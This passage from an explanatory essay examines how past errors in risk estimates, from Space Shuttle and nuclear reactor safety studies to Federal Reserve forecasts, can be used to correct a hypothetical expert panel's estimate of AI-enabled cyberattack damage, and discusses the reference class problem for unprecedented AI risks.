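The Brier score makes this problem worse. If a disaster doesn't happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001, so there is almost no penalty for being ten times too high. If it does happen, both score close to 1. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for extreme risks because it penalizes forecasters much more heavily for giving a tiny probability to something that then happens.

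## Have earlier estimates of rare disasters been tested by events?

Engineers have estimated the chances of severe accidents for decades, and enough accidents have happened to check the estimates for the Space Shuttle and nuclear reactors. Accidents were more common than official estimates implied, by a factor of about four for reactors and more than a thousand for the Shuttle. These estimates are closer in form to AI risk estimates than those in the other records, because each is a small probability of a severe event. The reactor estimates also combined the probabilities of smaller failures, as AI risk models do. But the evidence is limited to two lost spacecraft and three to five melted reactor cores.

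### Two losses in 135 flights

NASA flew the Shuttle 135 times between 1981 and 2011 and lost two crews, on Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. After the Challenger accident, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* for the commission investigating it. He found that working engineers at NASA put the chance of losing a Shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000, or about one loss in 300 years of daily launches.

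Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett list two other early estimates in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*. In 1982 a company called J. H. Wiggins used engineering judgement to estimate a range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. A year later R. K. Weatherwax made more use of data and estimated about 1 in 35. The last column of the table gives the chance of two or more losses in 135 flights under each estimate.

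| Source of the estimate | Chance of loss per flight | Chance of two or more losses |
|---|---|---|
| NASA managers | 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in a million |
| Wiggins | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 0.01% to 0.8% |
| NASA engineers | 1 in 100 | 39% |
| Weatherwax | 1 in 35 | 90% |

The actual loss rate was about 1 in 68, but two accidents don't determine the underlying risk very precisely. If every flight was equally risky, the 95% interval runs from 1 in 560 to 1 in 19. These data are enough to reject the managers' figure and Wiggins's whole range, but not to choose between the engineers' estimate and Weatherwax's.

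The managers' figure had little calculation behind it. Feynman quotes NASA's argument that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0", and he couldn't tell whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The figure itself is also uncertain. *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports a NASA director's recollection that the estimate before Challenger was 1 in 10,000. Estimates based on earlier rockets were much closer to the Shuttle's actual failure rate. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, or about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature rockets.

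Wiggins's range gives a rough normalised error, *x*, if we assume it was a 68% range. The middle estimate would then be about 1 in 3,200, with an uncertainty factor of about three, the same as the cyberattack panel's. The actual loss rate was 47 times the middle estimate, so *x* is 3.3.

### The first flights in hindsight

NASA later recalculated the risk of the early flights using a model that included everything it had learned in 30 years. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights, 1 in 10 on each of the next 16, and 1 in 90 by 2011. Even the engineers' estimate of 1 in 100 was therefore about ten times too low for the early flights.

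These figures come from a model and can't be checked closely against the accidents. At those odds, NASA would have expected to lose two or three Shuttles in the first 25 flights, but it lost one. The same odds give about a 25% chance of losing at most one, so NASA may have been lucky, or the recalculated risk may be too high.

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) found that the risk of flying the Space Shuttle barely fell during the first 25 flights because NASA had not dealt with the main causes of that risk. The risk fell substantially only after accidents had exposed them.

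Benjamin and colleagues removed the lessons of the two accidents from the model. They concluded that the risk just before Challenger's last flight was about five times what a detailed study would have estimated at the time. This factor comes from comparing two versions of one model, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison with a count of accidents.

Engineers already knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold, and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the spacecraft. On an earlier flight, hot gas had eroded a seal to a third of its radius. In a test, a seal had failed only when cut one full radius deep, so officials claimed a "safety factor of three". Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, and that nobody understood the erosion well enough to know it would stop at a third next time.

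The Shuttle risk estimate included the right route to disaster but gave it far too low a probability, whereas the physicists' mistakes came from leaving something out of their model. An AI risk model could make the same mistake as the Shuttle estimate even if it allowed generously for unlisted routes to harm.

Benjamin and colleagues also examined other rockets, most of which never had a formal risk estimate. For systems with at least five launches, 28% of the first five launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. The team estimated how much unknown or underrated hazards had added to each system's initial risk. For the Soviet Soyuz family, which was developed in a hurry, the total initial risk was about ten times the risk from known hazards. For the American Atlas it was about three times, and for Delta, which used proven technology from an earlier rocket, the two were almost equal.

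These are mostly base rates, since there were no earlier estimates to test. But they suggest that estimates for new technology built under time pressure, which would include estimates of AI risk, need the largest correction. The total risk halved about every 40 flights because engineers fixed the cause of each failure, but nobody can plan to learn about a catastrophe through repeated failures.

### How many reactor accidents count?

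The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), the forerunner of the AI panel's model, took 60 people three years and cost about $4 million. It estimated the chance of a core melt, when the reactor's fuel overheats and melts, at 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. It gave its probabilities an uncertainty of a factor of five either way. The team conceded that nobody could prove the study had considered every possible accident, but thought it unlikely that they had missed one that would significantly change the risk.

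By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,080 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year). Benjamin and colleagues count three core-melt accidents in that time: Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. The accident rate depends heavily on which accidents are considered relevant.

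| Accidents counted | Rate per reactor-year | 95% interval | Rate divided by the 1975 estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,700 | 4 |
| All three, with three separate melts at Fukushima | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 9,300 to 1 in 1,300 | 7 |
| The two in the first 4,000 reactor-years | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 17,000 to 1 in 550 | 10 |
| Fukushima only | 1 in 15,000 | 1 in 600,000 to 1 in 2,700 | 1.3 |

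The interval just includes the 1975 estimate if three accidents are counted, but not if five are. The calculation with five treats the three meltdowns at Fukushima as independent, although one earthquake and tsunami caused them all. Counting only the first 4,000 reactor-years exaggerates the rate, because that period ends soon after an accident.

The last row follows Benjamin and colleagues, who consider Fukushima the only accident caused by a known hazard. The accident at Three Mile Island became a core melt mainly because the control room had inadequate instruments, a problem the 1975 study had not considered. Chernobyl began when operators took wrong actions of a kind that risk analyses did not yet cover. The 1975 study may therefore have been accurate about the hazards it included, but regulators needed an estimate of the total risk.

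The 1975 study also covered only two types of American reactor. Only one of the three accidents, Three Mile Island, happened in the United States, and Chernobyl had a different design. In a separate estimate, Rose and Sweeting put the rate at one core melt per 3,704 reactor-years. They found little or no sign of learning from past accidents, depending on which database they used. They had to rely on lists from the Guardian newspaper and the energy researcher Benjamin Sovacool because the International Atomic Energy Agency has no public list. Fuller Treacy Money's *Physicist Reviews Nuclear Meltdowns* describes a wider count by a physicist named Cochran. That count implies about one accident per 1,300 reactor-years, but it includes reactor types that no longer operate commercially.

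### Was the estimate too low, or just too certain?

Experts had criticised the study's error bounds long before most of these reactor-years had passed. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, an outside review group could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but believed their error bounds were "greatly understated". The group's chairman, Harold Lewis, repeated both points in *Nuclear Reactors*, a television episode of The MacNeil/Lehrer Report.

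People closer to the industry disagreed about the details. Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study* concluded that the error bars were 13 times too small, but that the mean was probably 12 times too high. If that overestimate applied to core melts, three accidents would be very hard to explain. *WASH-1400* (1981), a journal article named after the study's report number, cites an industry report that described the bounds as "perhaps understated", but not necessarily by much.

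Science Applications describes the error bars as running from the 5th to the 95th percentile, so a factor of five corresponds to about 1.6 standard errors. If the true rate was four times the estimate, *x* is 1.4, which would be unremarkable for a well-calibrated estimate. If it was ten times the estimate, *x* is 2.4, which would be a clear surprise. Either way, the accidents provide only one normalised error, which can't show whether such studies tend to underestimate the rate or are simply too certain.

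The gap is wider for the worst accidents. Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012), in *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, compare later risk studies with the accidents that actually happened. Even the least optimistic of the usual estimates implied that about 0.1 large releases of radioactive material should be expected over the industry's history, but there had been two to four. They warn that such small numbers can't support broad conclusions, so they also looked at 99 nuclear accidents and incidents, both small and large, from Sovacool's database.

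The losses follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.7, so losses at least ten times as large are only about five times as rare. From this, Sornette and colleagues concluded that older risk studies had underestimated the frequency of billion-dollar losses about a hundredfold. Some of that gap may arise because Sovacool's figures include lost production and damage to the plant, which the 1975 study's property damage figures exclude.

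One extreme event can account for most of the damage in a historical record. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2015) examines 174 nuclear accidents since 1946 and attributes nearly 60% of their total damage to Fukushima. A total calculated in 2010 would have missed more than half of this damage. Sornette and colleagues found that incidents became about 70% less frequent as safety improved after Chernobyl, but saw no significant change in the proportion that were very costly.

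### What if the safety argument is wrong?

Nobody can check a claimed risk of one in a billion by counting accidents. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that such claims are usually conditional on an argument that might be wrong. Let X be the catastrophe and A mean that the safety argument is sound. A report can give only P(X|A), the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound. The actual chance is

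P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A).

Suppose a report gives the risk of a disaster as one in a billion, but its argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand if the argument is flawed. The chance that the argument is flawed and the disaster happens is then one in a million. Adding the risk of about one in a billion from the case where the argument is sound gives a total of just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

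Almost all of this risk comes from the second term, so a smaller number in the report would make no practical difference. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of a chance below 10^-40 that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a disastrous black hole. Even with that figure, the same assumptions about flaws would still give a risk of one in a million.

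Ord and colleagues estimated the rate of flawed arguments from retractions of scientific papers. In MEDLINE, a database of biomedical research, journals had retracted about 6 papers in every 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 0.1% and 1% if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues regard this as a lower bound, because journals retract papers only for serious flaws that other scientists notice.

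Biomedical papers are a questionable substitute for risk assessments, though, and Ord and colleagues accept that the hard sciences may make fewer errors. Some retractions are due to misconduct, and a flawed paper can still reach the right conclusion. The team's other evidence has the same weakness. For example, about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals were wrong, mostly because of rounding and copying mistakes.

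A closer example is the safety report for a collider in New York, which relied on an analysis that put the risk of creating a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year. The analysis had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of at least one error. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a flaw in the analysis, which had not allowed for the fact that only survivors can look back at a safe history. Their corrected upper limit was lower, at one in a trillion.

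The second unknown, P(X|not A), has no historical record behind it, and nobody can measure it. It is roughly the risk that someone would assign without the report's argument, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have very little idea what it should be. In the example above, changing it from one in a thousand to one in ten raises the answer to one in 10,000, while changing it to one in a million lowers the answer to two in a billion, which is 50,000 times smaller.

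This objection weakens the one-in-a-million figure more than it weakens the argument. Ord and colleagues point out that even a 10% chance that their correction is right should raise the estimate from one in a billion to about one in ten million. Having several independent safety arguments can reduce the problem, since a catastrophe would then require all of them to fail.

The argument has much less effect on estimates that aren't tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) notes that the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. The cyberattack panel gives a 1.8% chance of exceeding the regulator's limit. Even if a flaw in its model made exceeding the limit certain, the chance of a flaw would have to be above 3.3% to raise the total above 5%. Retraction rates would not justify assuming a chance that high, but the known gaps in AI risk models might.

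### Engineers could test the parts

Shuttle and reactor engineers had much better data than an AI panel has. The 1975 study used failure records for pumps, pipes and valves. NASA had run the Shuttle's main engines for about 250,000 seconds and seen around 16 serious failures, 13 of them in the first half. Feynman reasoned that there might well be at least one more surprise in the next 250,000 seconds, which gives a risk of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, excluding problems NASA already knew about. An AI developer could make a similar estimate from unexpected incidents in testing, but most such incidents would be weak evidence of how much damage criminals could do.

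*Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with Challenger and argues that the evidence differs only in degree, because the Shuttle engineers had no large statistical trials either. But they did have records of nearly 2,900 rocket flights, which indicated a risk far above the managers' figure. Without that kind of evidence, estimates can differ enormously. *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood* (Beard, Rowe and Fox, 2020) describes two estimates of the risk of a pandemic from laboratory research on influenza. Both used the same simple model, but they were more than seven orders of magnitude apart, so at least one must be wrong by a factor of 3,000 or more.

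Reactor risk studies also consider only unintentional failures, according to Sornette and colleagues, while the cyberattack panel has to predict the actions of people who deliberately look for weaknesses. For both reasons, a careful AI estimate could easily be off by more than the 1975 study's factor of four to ten.

However, the Shuttle and reactor cases are famous partly because they went wrong. An estimate for a dam or chemical plant that never has a disaster gets little attention, and the lack of a disaster is almost no evidence that the estimate was right. If 100 plants each have a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of disaster, they will probably go 20 years without one, but they would probably do so even if the real risk were three times higher. The famous cases can therefore show that official estimates are sometimes much too low, but not how often. A fair error record would need to include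 all such estimates, chosen before anyone knew which plants would fail.

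## How much does the choice of record change the corrected estimate?

The choice of record can decide whether an estimate of AI risk passes a legal limit, depending on where the limit is. The cyberattack panel gave a median damage of $10 billion and an uncertainty factor of three, and the regulator accepts at most a 5% chance of damage above the limit. With a limit of $100 billion, even a small correction for overconfidence makes the estimate fail, so it hardly matters whether the correction comes from physics or energy forecasting. With a limit of $500 billion, the estimate passes with the physics correction but fails with the one from energy forecasting.

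### Widening the range

Shlyakhter's correction leaves the median unchanged and widens the range around it. The panel's standard error is a factor of three. Without the correction, errors are assumed to follow a bell curve and a 95% range extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so the top of the panel's range is 3^1.96, or about 9, times the median. With *u* = 1, the value for physical measurements, the range extends 3.8 standard errors and its top is 3^3.8, or about 65, times the median. With *u* = 3, the value for population and energy projections, it extends about 8.1 standard errors and its top is 3^8.1, or about 7,000, times the median.

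A limit of $500 billion is 50 times the median, or 3.56 standard errors above it (log 50 / log 3). With *u* = 1, the chance of an error at least that large in either direction is exp(−3.56/1.3), or 6.5%. Half of those errors are on the high side, so the chance of exceeding the limit is about 3%. With *u* = 3, the chance of an error that large in either direction is exp(−3.56/2.7), or 27%, and the chance of exceeding the limit is about 13%.

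| Correction | Median | 95% range | Chance above $100 billion | Chance above $500 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10 billion | $1.2 billion to $86 billion | 1.8% | 0.02% |
| Widen, *u* = 1 | $10 billion | $150 million to $650 billion | 11.5% | 3% |
| Widen, *u* = 3 | $10 billion | $1.4 million to $70 trillion | 23% | 13% |
| Move up by 1.4 standard errors | $47 billion | $5.4 billion to $400 billion | 24% | 1.5% |

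The chance of exceeding $100 billion passes 5% once *u* reaches about a third, far below the values that fit Shlyakhter's data. For $500 billion, *u* has to reach about 1.35, only a little above the physics value. A regulator who thought the panel only slightly more overconfident than physicists might therefore still reject the estimate.

Since 3.8 is about twice 1.96, a common shortcut is to double every 95% range. *Factoring out bias and overconfidence*, by Siegrist, Ferson and Finkel, attributes this rule to Shlyakhter. On a logarithmic scale, doubling the range means squaring the factor, which increases it from 8.6 to 74. It is easy to double the factor itself by mistake, which gives only 17 and misses most of the correction.

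The range for *u* = 3 is too wide to treat as a forecast. It leaves a 2.5% chance that damage will exceed $70 trillion, more than half of the world's yearly economic output, and a 2.5% chance that a year of AI-enabled attacks will cost less than $1.4 million in total, although a single ransomware attack can cost more than that.

The panel's range is not unusually wide for this method. In Shlyakhter's worked example, the cancer risk to children who swallow soil containing benzene, the uncertainties combine to a factor of about 3.7. With *u* = 1, the 95th percentile of that risk rises from about 8 times the median to nearly 50 times. Problems arise when an analyst takes a *u* of 3 from forecasters who gave narrow ranges and applies it to experts who gave a wide one.

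Suppose a second panel has the same median but is uncertain only by a factor of 1.5. With *u* = 3, the top of its 95% range is 27 times the median, which is believable for cybercrime. Its chance of exceeding $500 billion is 1.4%, so it passes, while the first panel fails at 13%. That is the right result if the second panel knows more. But the formula gives the same result if the second panel simply thought less about what could go wrong, and in that case the correction penalises the more careful panel.

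Shlyakhter advised analysts to work out the uncertainty by a standard method first, then apply the correction openly so that others could reverse it. He also thought it would often be better for the experts, rather than the decision-makers, to add the safety factor. If both add one, they correct the same fault twice.

### Moving the estimate

Widening a range doesn't help much when past estimates all erred in the same direction. Siegrist and colleagues cite studies in which doctors overestimated terminally ill patients' survival time by a factor of about 5.3 on average. Dividing a prognosis of 53 weeks by 5.3 gives ten weeks, whereas a wider range would still be centred on 53.

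The 2022 forecasts of AI progress would need to be shifted up by 0.7 standard errors for the experts and 1.4 for the superforecasters. Moving the panel's median by the same amounts raises it to $22 billion or $47 billion. The larger shift gives a 24% chance of exceeding $100 billion, almost the same as widening with *u* = 3. The chance of exceeding $500 billion is 1.5% after the shift but 13% after the widening, because shifting the distribution doesn't thicken its tail.

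There is little reason to shift an estimate of damage by this amount, though, because the 2022 errors were in forecasts of test scores. Forecasts of AI's effects on the world have been both too high and too low.

Siegrist and colleagues prefer to add the whole distribution of past errors to a new estimate, which corrects both its centre and its width. The superforecasters' four errors were 0.8, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0 standard errors. Adding these to the panel's median gives possible damages of $24 billion, $42 billion, $52 billion and $90 billion. None exceeds $100 billion, but four errors can't show how likely a larger error is. Without an allowance for the small sample, this method never produces an error larger than the largest in the record, which is a serious weakness in an estimate of catastrophe.

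### Correcting a single probability

If the panel instead gives a single probability of catastrophe, such as 5%, there is no range to widen. The correction from geopolitical forecasting raises the odds, here 1 to 19, to the power *a*. For example, *a* = 2.5 lowers the 5% estimate to about 0.06%, and *a* = 0.5 increases it to about 19%.

Values fitted to real forecasts produce an even wider range of corrected estimates. The tournament crowds' averages were too cautious because each forecaster had only part of the evidence, and their fitted values, from 1.78 to 3.08, lower a 5% estimate to between 0.5% and 0.01%. The value fitted to the Canadian intelligence reports, 2.2, lowers it to 0.15%. Individual tournament forecasters were slightly overconfident, and their value of 0.79 raises the 5% estimate to 9%.

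The national security officials' *a* of 0.14 gives a corrected estimate of 40%, but it comes from statements that they rated 80% likely. Statements that they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time, which implies an *a* of 0.34 and a corrected estimate of 27%. The 0.34 is the better guide to a small probability, although neither value is much help with events that have never happened.

All these figures assume the forecasters started from 50%, but forecasters rarely write down their starting point. If they started from 1% instead, their evidence raised the odds about fivefold. Sharpening with *a* = 2.5 turns that into a 62-fold increase, so the corrected probability is 39% instead of 0.06%.

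Reactor accidents suggest a simpler correction. Core melts happened between four and ten times as often as the 1975 study estimated, and multiplying 5% by the same factors gives 20% to 50%. This is a crude use of the record, because the study's estimate was 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year, and multipliers for tiny probabilities don't apply well to moderate ones. For example, the Shuttle managers' estimate was too low by a factor of nearly 1,500, but a 5% probability can't be too low by more than a factor of 20.

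### Moving a date

Suppose a scenario like *AI 2027* puts an event 24 months away. Two of that scenario's authors estimated that progress was at 65% to 75% of the predicted pace, which would stretch the 24 months to between 32 and 37. This correction assumes that the whole scenario will lag by the same proportion, including the later part, in which AI takes over most AI research. The grading of predictions for 2025 couldn't test that assumption.

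Using the surveys of AI researchers would instead move the date earlier. In 2023, the researchers gave an even chance that AI could solve a famous open mathematics problem within 27 years, and it took about three. Dividing the scenario's 24 months by the same factor of nine gives less than three months.

Another forecast in the same survey can be used to check this correction. The survey's combined date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, about 24 years away. Dividing that wait by nine gives mid-2026, which has passed without such machines. The mathematics problem also had the longest predicted wait of the 39 tasks, so it had the most room to be solved early. Applying a survey's largest error to all its dates will usually overcorrect them.

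### The corrections side by side

| Record | Fault found | Correction | Effect on the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical measurements | Ranges too narrow | Widen about twofold | Chance above $500 billion rises from 0.02% to 3% |
| Population and energy projections | Ranges much too narrow | Widen about fourfold | The same chance rises to 13% |
| Forecasts of AI test scores, 2022 | Expected too little progress | Move up by 0.7 to 1.4 standard errors | The same chance rises to between 0.2% and 1.5% |
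| Survey of AI researchers, mathematics question | Date much too late | Divide the wait by nine | 24 months becomes less than three |
| *AI 2027* | Expected too much progress | Divide the wait by 0.65 to 0.75 | 24 months becomes 32 to 37 |
| National security officials | Probabilities too extreme | Soften, *a* = 0.14 to 0.34 | 5% becomes 27% to 40% |
| Canadian intelligence reports and tournament averages | Probabilities too cautious | Sharpen, *a* = 1.78 to 3.08 | 5% becomes 0.01% to 0.5% |
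| Reactor risk study | Accidents more frequent than estimated | Multiply by 4 to 10 | 5% becomes 20% to 50% |

Averaging these corrections would make no sense, because some move the estimate in opposite directions and others fix different faults. An analyst has to choose a record and defend the choice. It is safer to do this before calculating the result, since anyone who has seen this table can pick the record that gives the answer they want.

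### How the Federal Reserve chooses its record

The US Federal Reserve has made this kind of choice in public since 2007. Members of its interest-rate committee regularly publish projections for growth, unemployment and inflation, and the Fed puts a range around them based on the typical size of forecasters' errors over the previous 20 years. If past errors are a good guide, about 70% of outcomes should fall within that range.

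For a committee member who projects growth of 3% a year, the Federal Reserve's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) gives a range of 1.3% to 4.7% in the current year and 0.8% to 5.2% two years later. The members' projections differ from one another by much less than the average past error, so an AI panel that judges its uncertainty by how much its members disagree may underestimate it.

In *Gauging the Uncertainty of the Economic Outlook Using Historical Forecasting Errors*, Reifschneider and Tulip (2017) base their ranges on past errors rather than forecasters' own confidence, because even experts tend to be overconfident. A record of real errors also reflects every cause of those errors, including causes nobody has identified.

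The Federal Reserve's record combines forecasts from its policy committee with forecasts from its staff, the Congressional Budget Office, the White House and two surveys of private forecasters. Reifschneider and Tulip added the other sources because the committee's older forecasts looked at most a year and a half ahead and the committee had changed its measure of inflation several times.

They then checked whether the borrowing was reasonable. The forecasters' typical errors usually differed by only one or two tenths of a percentage point, so one group's errors were a fair substitute for another's. But their errors were also correlated, typically at 0.85 to 0.98, because they missed the same events. Six sets of forecasts therefore provide little more independent evidence than one, and the same would be true of several AI panels that had read the same research.

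The ranges also depend on which 20 years the record covers. The next table compares the errors that Reifschneider and Tulip calculated for 1996 to 2015 with those for 2005 to 2024 in the Federal Reserve's *Summary of Economic Projections* (2025). Both periods include the 2008 financial crisis, but only the second includes the 2020 pandemic and the inflation that followed. Each cell gives the range in percentage points for the current year, the next year and the year after, for forecasts made around midyear.

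| Quantity | Errors from 1996–2015 | Errors from 2005–2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | ±1.4, ±2.1, ±2.2 | ±1.7, ±1.8, ±2.2 |
| Unemployment rate | ±0.4, ±1.3, ±1.8 | ±0.9, ±1.4, ±1.9 |
| Consumer price inflation | ±0.8, ±1.0, ±1.0 | ±1.0, ±1.7, ±1.4 |
| Short-term interest rates | ±0.7, ±2.0, ±2.2 | ±0.7, ±1.8, ±2.3 |

The range for current-year unemployment more than doubled and the range for next year's inflation grew by about two-thirds, while the range for next year's growth narrowed slightly. Moving the period forward by one year makes little difference. Of the growth and inflation ranges in the 2026 report, only the one for next year's inflation changed, from ±1.7 to ±1.6.

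Choosing a period without either crisis makes a much larger difference. *Accounting for Uncertainty and Risks in Monetary Policy* (Bauer, Berge and colleagues, 2025) compares forecasts from 1983 to 2003, when the economy was unusually stable, with forecasts from 2004 to 2024. The typical error in forecasts four quarters ahead rose from 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points for growth, from 1.1 to 1.9 for inflation and from 0.7 to 1.6 for unemployment.

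Suppose a forecaster expects growth of 2% next year. If errors follow a bell curve, the earlier record gives an 11% chance that the economy will shrink and the later one gives 25%. Someone who will accept at most a 15% chance of that would find the risk acceptable using the earlier record but not the later one, although both come from the same survey of forecasters.

Bauer and colleagues' later figure for growth is well above the central bank's own ±1.8, even though the periods are nearly the same. This is probably because the central bank compares each fourth quarter with the previous year's, while a quarterly comparison also includes the collapse in the spring of 2020 and the rebound a year later. So the way an analyst measures errors can change the width of the range, even after the forecasters and the period have been chosen.

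As Reifschneider and Tulip point out, using a 20-year record that contains the 2008 crisis assumes that such crises happen once every 20 years. If they are rarer, the ranges are too wide. Under the current practice, 2008 and 2009 will both have dropped out of the record by 2030. The ranges may then narrow even if forecasters are no better at predicting a crisis.

The Federal Reserve uses past errors to set the width of its ranges but not to adjust the projections. Forecasters had overestimated future interest rates since the mid-1980s, and from 1996 to 2015 their forecasts about three years ahead were too high by 1.8 percentage points on average. Reifschneider and Tulip still didn't adjust the projections, because they expected forecasters to learn from their mistakes.

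Committee members can say whether they think uncertainty is higher than, lower than or similar to the 20-year average, but their answers don't change the published range. Readers can therefore see the historical record and the experts' judgement separately. An AI panel could copy this arrangement even if it chose a very different record.

Copying the method itself would mean replacing the panel's stated range with one based on the size of similar past errors. The forecasts of AI companies' revenue, public concern and AI-assisted work missed by a typical factor of about 2.2. Using that figure would narrow the range of the cyberattack panel, whose own factor is three. But three ordinary forecasts, looking a year or less ahead, are weak evidence that a panel on catastrophic damage is too uncertain.

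According to Bauer and colleagues, Canada's central bank stopped publishing ranges based on past errors after the oil price shock of 2014–15, and Norway's stopped at the start of the pandemic. The Federal Reserve may change its practice too. Saphir reported in June 2026 that its chair, Kevin Warsh, had submitted no projections of his own and was setting up a task force to review how the Fed communicates.

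In March 2026, the European Central Bank dropped the forecast ranges it based on past errors and published three alternative scenarios instead. The bank's staff explained that such ranges "would not, in the present circumstances, provide a reliable indication" of the uncertainty (quoted in *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch*, 2026). They had a long record of errors in forecasting the same quantities for the same economy, but judged that conditions had become too unusual to rely on it.

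## Can any record fit a risk that has never occurred?

No record fits an unprecedented catastrophe as well as flood records fit floods. An analyst can still use one by assuming that people estimating the new risk make errors similar to those in the record. Nobody can check that assumption directly for AI catastrophes, and researchers disagree about whether it is good enough to act on.

### One case, many classes

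The logician John Venn pointed out in *The Logic of Chance* (1866) that every person or event has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. An insurer who wants to know how likely a 50-year-old man is to live another ten years could look at men of 50, people with his illness or people in his town, and would get a different answer from each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

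In 1949 Hans Reichenbach proposed using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. This rule doesn't settle which class to use when a case belongs to two overlapping classes and there are no statistics for the overlap. Suppose 3% of 60-year-old drivers and 9% of sports car drivers crash each year, and an insurer has no data on 60-year-olds who drive sports cars. Their crash rate could be between the two figures, below both or above both. An AI risk panel is in a similar position. There are scored forecasts about AI and a few scored estimates of rare disasters, but no scored estimates of rare disasters caused by AI.

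Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that all the main accounts of probability face some version of the problem, not only those that define probability as a frequency. A panel that calls its figures degrees of belief can escape the problem if it allows any consistent set of beliefs, but then it can give no reason why those beliefs should guide anyone's decisions.

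### The argument that AI has no reference class

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that human extinction caused by AI is too unlike any past event to estimate usefully. They say that a forecaster can convince a sceptic by extrapolating from past cases, calculating from a trusted theory, or offering a personal judgement, but that none of these works for AI extinction.

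Past cases are a very good guide to the odds of a coin toss and a fairly good one to the odds of a car accident, where the choice of data might change an insurer's estimate by 20%. They are a weaker guide to political events. Tetlock has said that Greece leaving the euro could be classed as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced change of currency. For human extinction caused by AI, people have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They concede that no event has a single correct reference class, so the difference between AI and car accidents is one of degree.

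No theory of technology and politics is reliable enough to replace past cases, so estimates of unprecedented AI risks have to rely on judgement. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters said at most a hundredth of that.

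A good track record doesn't settle who is right. Few people would believe a forecaster who had called elections accurately and then predicted that aliens would land within a year. Track records are also a poor way to detect overestimates of rare risks. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. The second overstates a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that if the two forecast different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about a trillion events to show reliably that the first has the better Brier score, or about a hundred million with a logarithmic score.

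Their conclusion that this kind of error is undetectable is too strong. If both people forecast the same events, most of the luck cancels out, and roughly 100,000 events are enough to detect it. Only about 1,000 of those would have true probabilities below 1%, so a test restricted to rare events could be much smaller. But the IARPA tournaments had only about 500 events, and few of them were that unlikely.

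Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also about policy. They think governments owe an explanation to the people whose freedom they restrict, and that a number without a method behind it isn't one. They don't object to forecasts of AI milestones or economic effects, where they think past accuracy is some evidence of future accuracy. They would probably accept an estimate of ordinary AI-assisted cybercrime, but an estimate of the chance that damage exceeds $500 billion is closer to the kind they reject.

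### Comparing estimates instead of events

The main reply is that an error record only needs past estimates that people made in a similar way and could later check, so it doesn't have to include any catastrophes. Shlyakhter relied on this reasoning when he proposed applying his physics correction to estimates of extreme sea-level rise. Scientists can overlook sources of error whether they are measuring a particle's mass or estimating sea-level rise, even though the two subjects have little in common.

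Sweden's government has borrowed a record in this way. *The Uniqueness Trap* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues, 2025) describes a Swedish official who needed to know in 2004 how much money to collect from the nuclear industry for dismantling its reactors and storing the waste for centuries. No country had done this before. Flyvbjerg had data on cost overruns for roads, bridges, tunnels and railways, but at first thought they would be no help. The official suggested using those overruns as a minimum, on the assumption that decommissioning would be riskier than building a road, and raising the payments later if necessary.

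The official only had to believe that reactor costs were at least as hard to predict as road costs, not that reactors were like roads. Sweden could also correct a floor that proved too low, because the payments would continue for decades. A regulator who relies on a floor to approve a dangerous AI model may not get a chance to correct it.

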